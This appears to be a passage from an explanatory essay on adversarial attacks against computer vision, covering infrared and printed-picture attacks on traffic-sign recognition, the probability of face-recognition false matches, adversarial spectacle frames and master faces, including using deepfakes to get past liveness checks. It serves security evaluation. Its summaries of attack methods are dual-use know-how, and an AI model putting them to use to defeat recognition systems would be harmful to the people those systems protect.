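The objection is strongest for an attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign, because he could just remove the sign. It is weaker for an attacker who wants cars to brake, because removing a 120 km/h sign doesn't make anybody brake. He would have to put up a false stop sign or a much lower limit, and many human drivers would slow down too. His plan relies on an automated car braking while the driver behind sees no reason to, which can happen if he alters a sign so that only machines misread it. Zimmer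 and colleagues also mention attackers who want to affect only one manufacturer's cars, which a false sign can't do.

Attackers may also want to avoid being noticed. Zimmer and colleagues' infrared device costs less than $50, fits behind a bush and leaves no mark on the sign. They report success rates of up to 100% on physical signs, including from a car moving at up to 30 km/h. But sunlight weakens the effect. In their digital tests on German signs, the success rate for the braking goal fell to 41% at 4,000 lux, and Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on sunny afternoons. The attack also works only on cameras without an infrared filter.

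Ma, Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker using their pictures doesn't need to tamper with a sign. The attacker can put a picture on a billboard, a shirt or the back of a van, where it may look like ordinary decoration. In their survey of 121 people, 21% thought the picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many people might find it odd.

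These replies explain why some attackers might prefer a subtle method, but they don't justify a budget of 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker may gain deniability or more time before discovery if his alteration is hard to spot, but they argue that he doesn't need it to be invisible and will use a larger change if a small one fails. The infrared patterns and the false advertisements are large changes to what the camera records. A tester who takes the braking attacker seriously should therefore allow such changes in the closeness test, along with false signs where there was no sign before.

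### Claiming an identity or searching a list

Face-recognition systems work in two ways that give an attacker very different options. In *verification*, a person first claims an identity, for example by showing a badge, and the system compares their face with the stored photograph of the person they claim to be. In *identification*, the system searches a list of enrolled people for a match, without a claimed identity.

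Suppose a burglar has stolen Anna's badge. Under verification, he must pass for Anna, so his goal has the single pair (burglar, Anna) and an ordinary targeted test measures the risk. Under identification, he can pass for anyone with access, so his goal is any-target. The students in Lin and colleagues' example have the same freedom if the system recognises people without asking who they are.

A burglar may also have some choice under verification if he can decide whose badge to steal. But he has to choose before he faces the camera, and each attempt tests only one identity. The random-target attack models his chances fairly well if he just happens to find a badge, and the exhaustive attack does so if the system searches a list, because he then needs to match only the easiest target.

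The difference grows with the number of people enrolled. If a stranger's face matches any one stored photograph with probability q, and the matches are independent, the chance that it matches somebody on a list of N people is

P(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With q at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false match is 0.01% for one claimed identity, 9.5% for a list of 1,000 and over 99% for a list of 50,000. An operator can require a closer match as the list grows, but will then turn away more real staff.

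Gilmer and colleagues describe a camera system that detects the faces of people banned from an area. The banned group wants to get any one of its members inside. The source set contains all the banned people, and the targets are "no match" and anyone who isn't banned. The group can send whichever member is easiest to disguise, so the attackers can choose among sources as well as targets.

### Spectacle frames and master faces

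In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on spectacle frames to fool face-recognition systems. Eykholt and colleagues describe the attack as successful but note that the pose, distance and lighting hardly varied. Sharif later co-wrote Lin's group-based study, which also used such frames.

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that an intruder would choose such eyeglass frames at a guarded entrance. He would also want to fool the guard, and a good mask could deceive both the guard and the camera. The guard might also compare him with the photograph that the system returned. If nobody is watching, the intruder can hold up anything that fools the camera. A bank that tests only frames may therefore overestimate how safe its vault is.

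Each pair of these frames is made for one wearer and one target. A master face matches many people, so an attacker can use it without knowing whose account he is attacking. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) made such faces in less than a day on an ordinary computer. It used a public image generator, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic face, and adjusted the numbers so that the face matched more people in a database.

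*Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggests why one master face can match many people. A recognition system converts each face into a point in a high-dimensional space and accepts two faces as the same person if their points are close. The researchers suspect that master faces lie where many people's points cluster. They also simulated showing the faces to a camera, and most still matched the wrong people.

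Crowding would affect some groups more than others. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* found that the faces of white men over 60 varied less than those of younger groups, so one older face could match a larger share of that group. Few of the paper's nine master faces were female, which it links to women making up only 22% of the faces in the database. An organisation's risk may therefore depend on the demographics of its staff as well as their number.

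*Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) extended the attack to systems that measure the shape of a face. One three-dimensional face matched more than 32% of the people in a Texas database. In a system that checks one claimed identity, the face would succeed about a third of the time against such a person chosen at random. In a system that searches ten such people, it would match at least one of them 98% of the time if the matches were independent. An attacker with three stolen badges might even use the same face to pass for three members of staff in turn at a vault that checks claimed identities.

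Later work was more sceptical. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) points out that earlier studies used older recognition models and small tests, and rarely tested the faces on models other than the one used to make them. In the paper's experiments, faces made with one model and tested on another did about as well as an ordinary stranger's face. The paper predicts that future systems will be even less vulnerable as they become better at telling people apart.

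The high match rates therefore mostly apply to an attacker who has the right recognition model, or a close copy. Even when Paik, Kim and colleagues tailored the faces to such a model in their 2026 tests, success was rare. A small chance of matching each identity matters more when the system searches a long list. Cameras that check for a live person can stop some of these attacks, but according to the 2021 study, an attacker could animate a master face with deepfake software to get past such a check.
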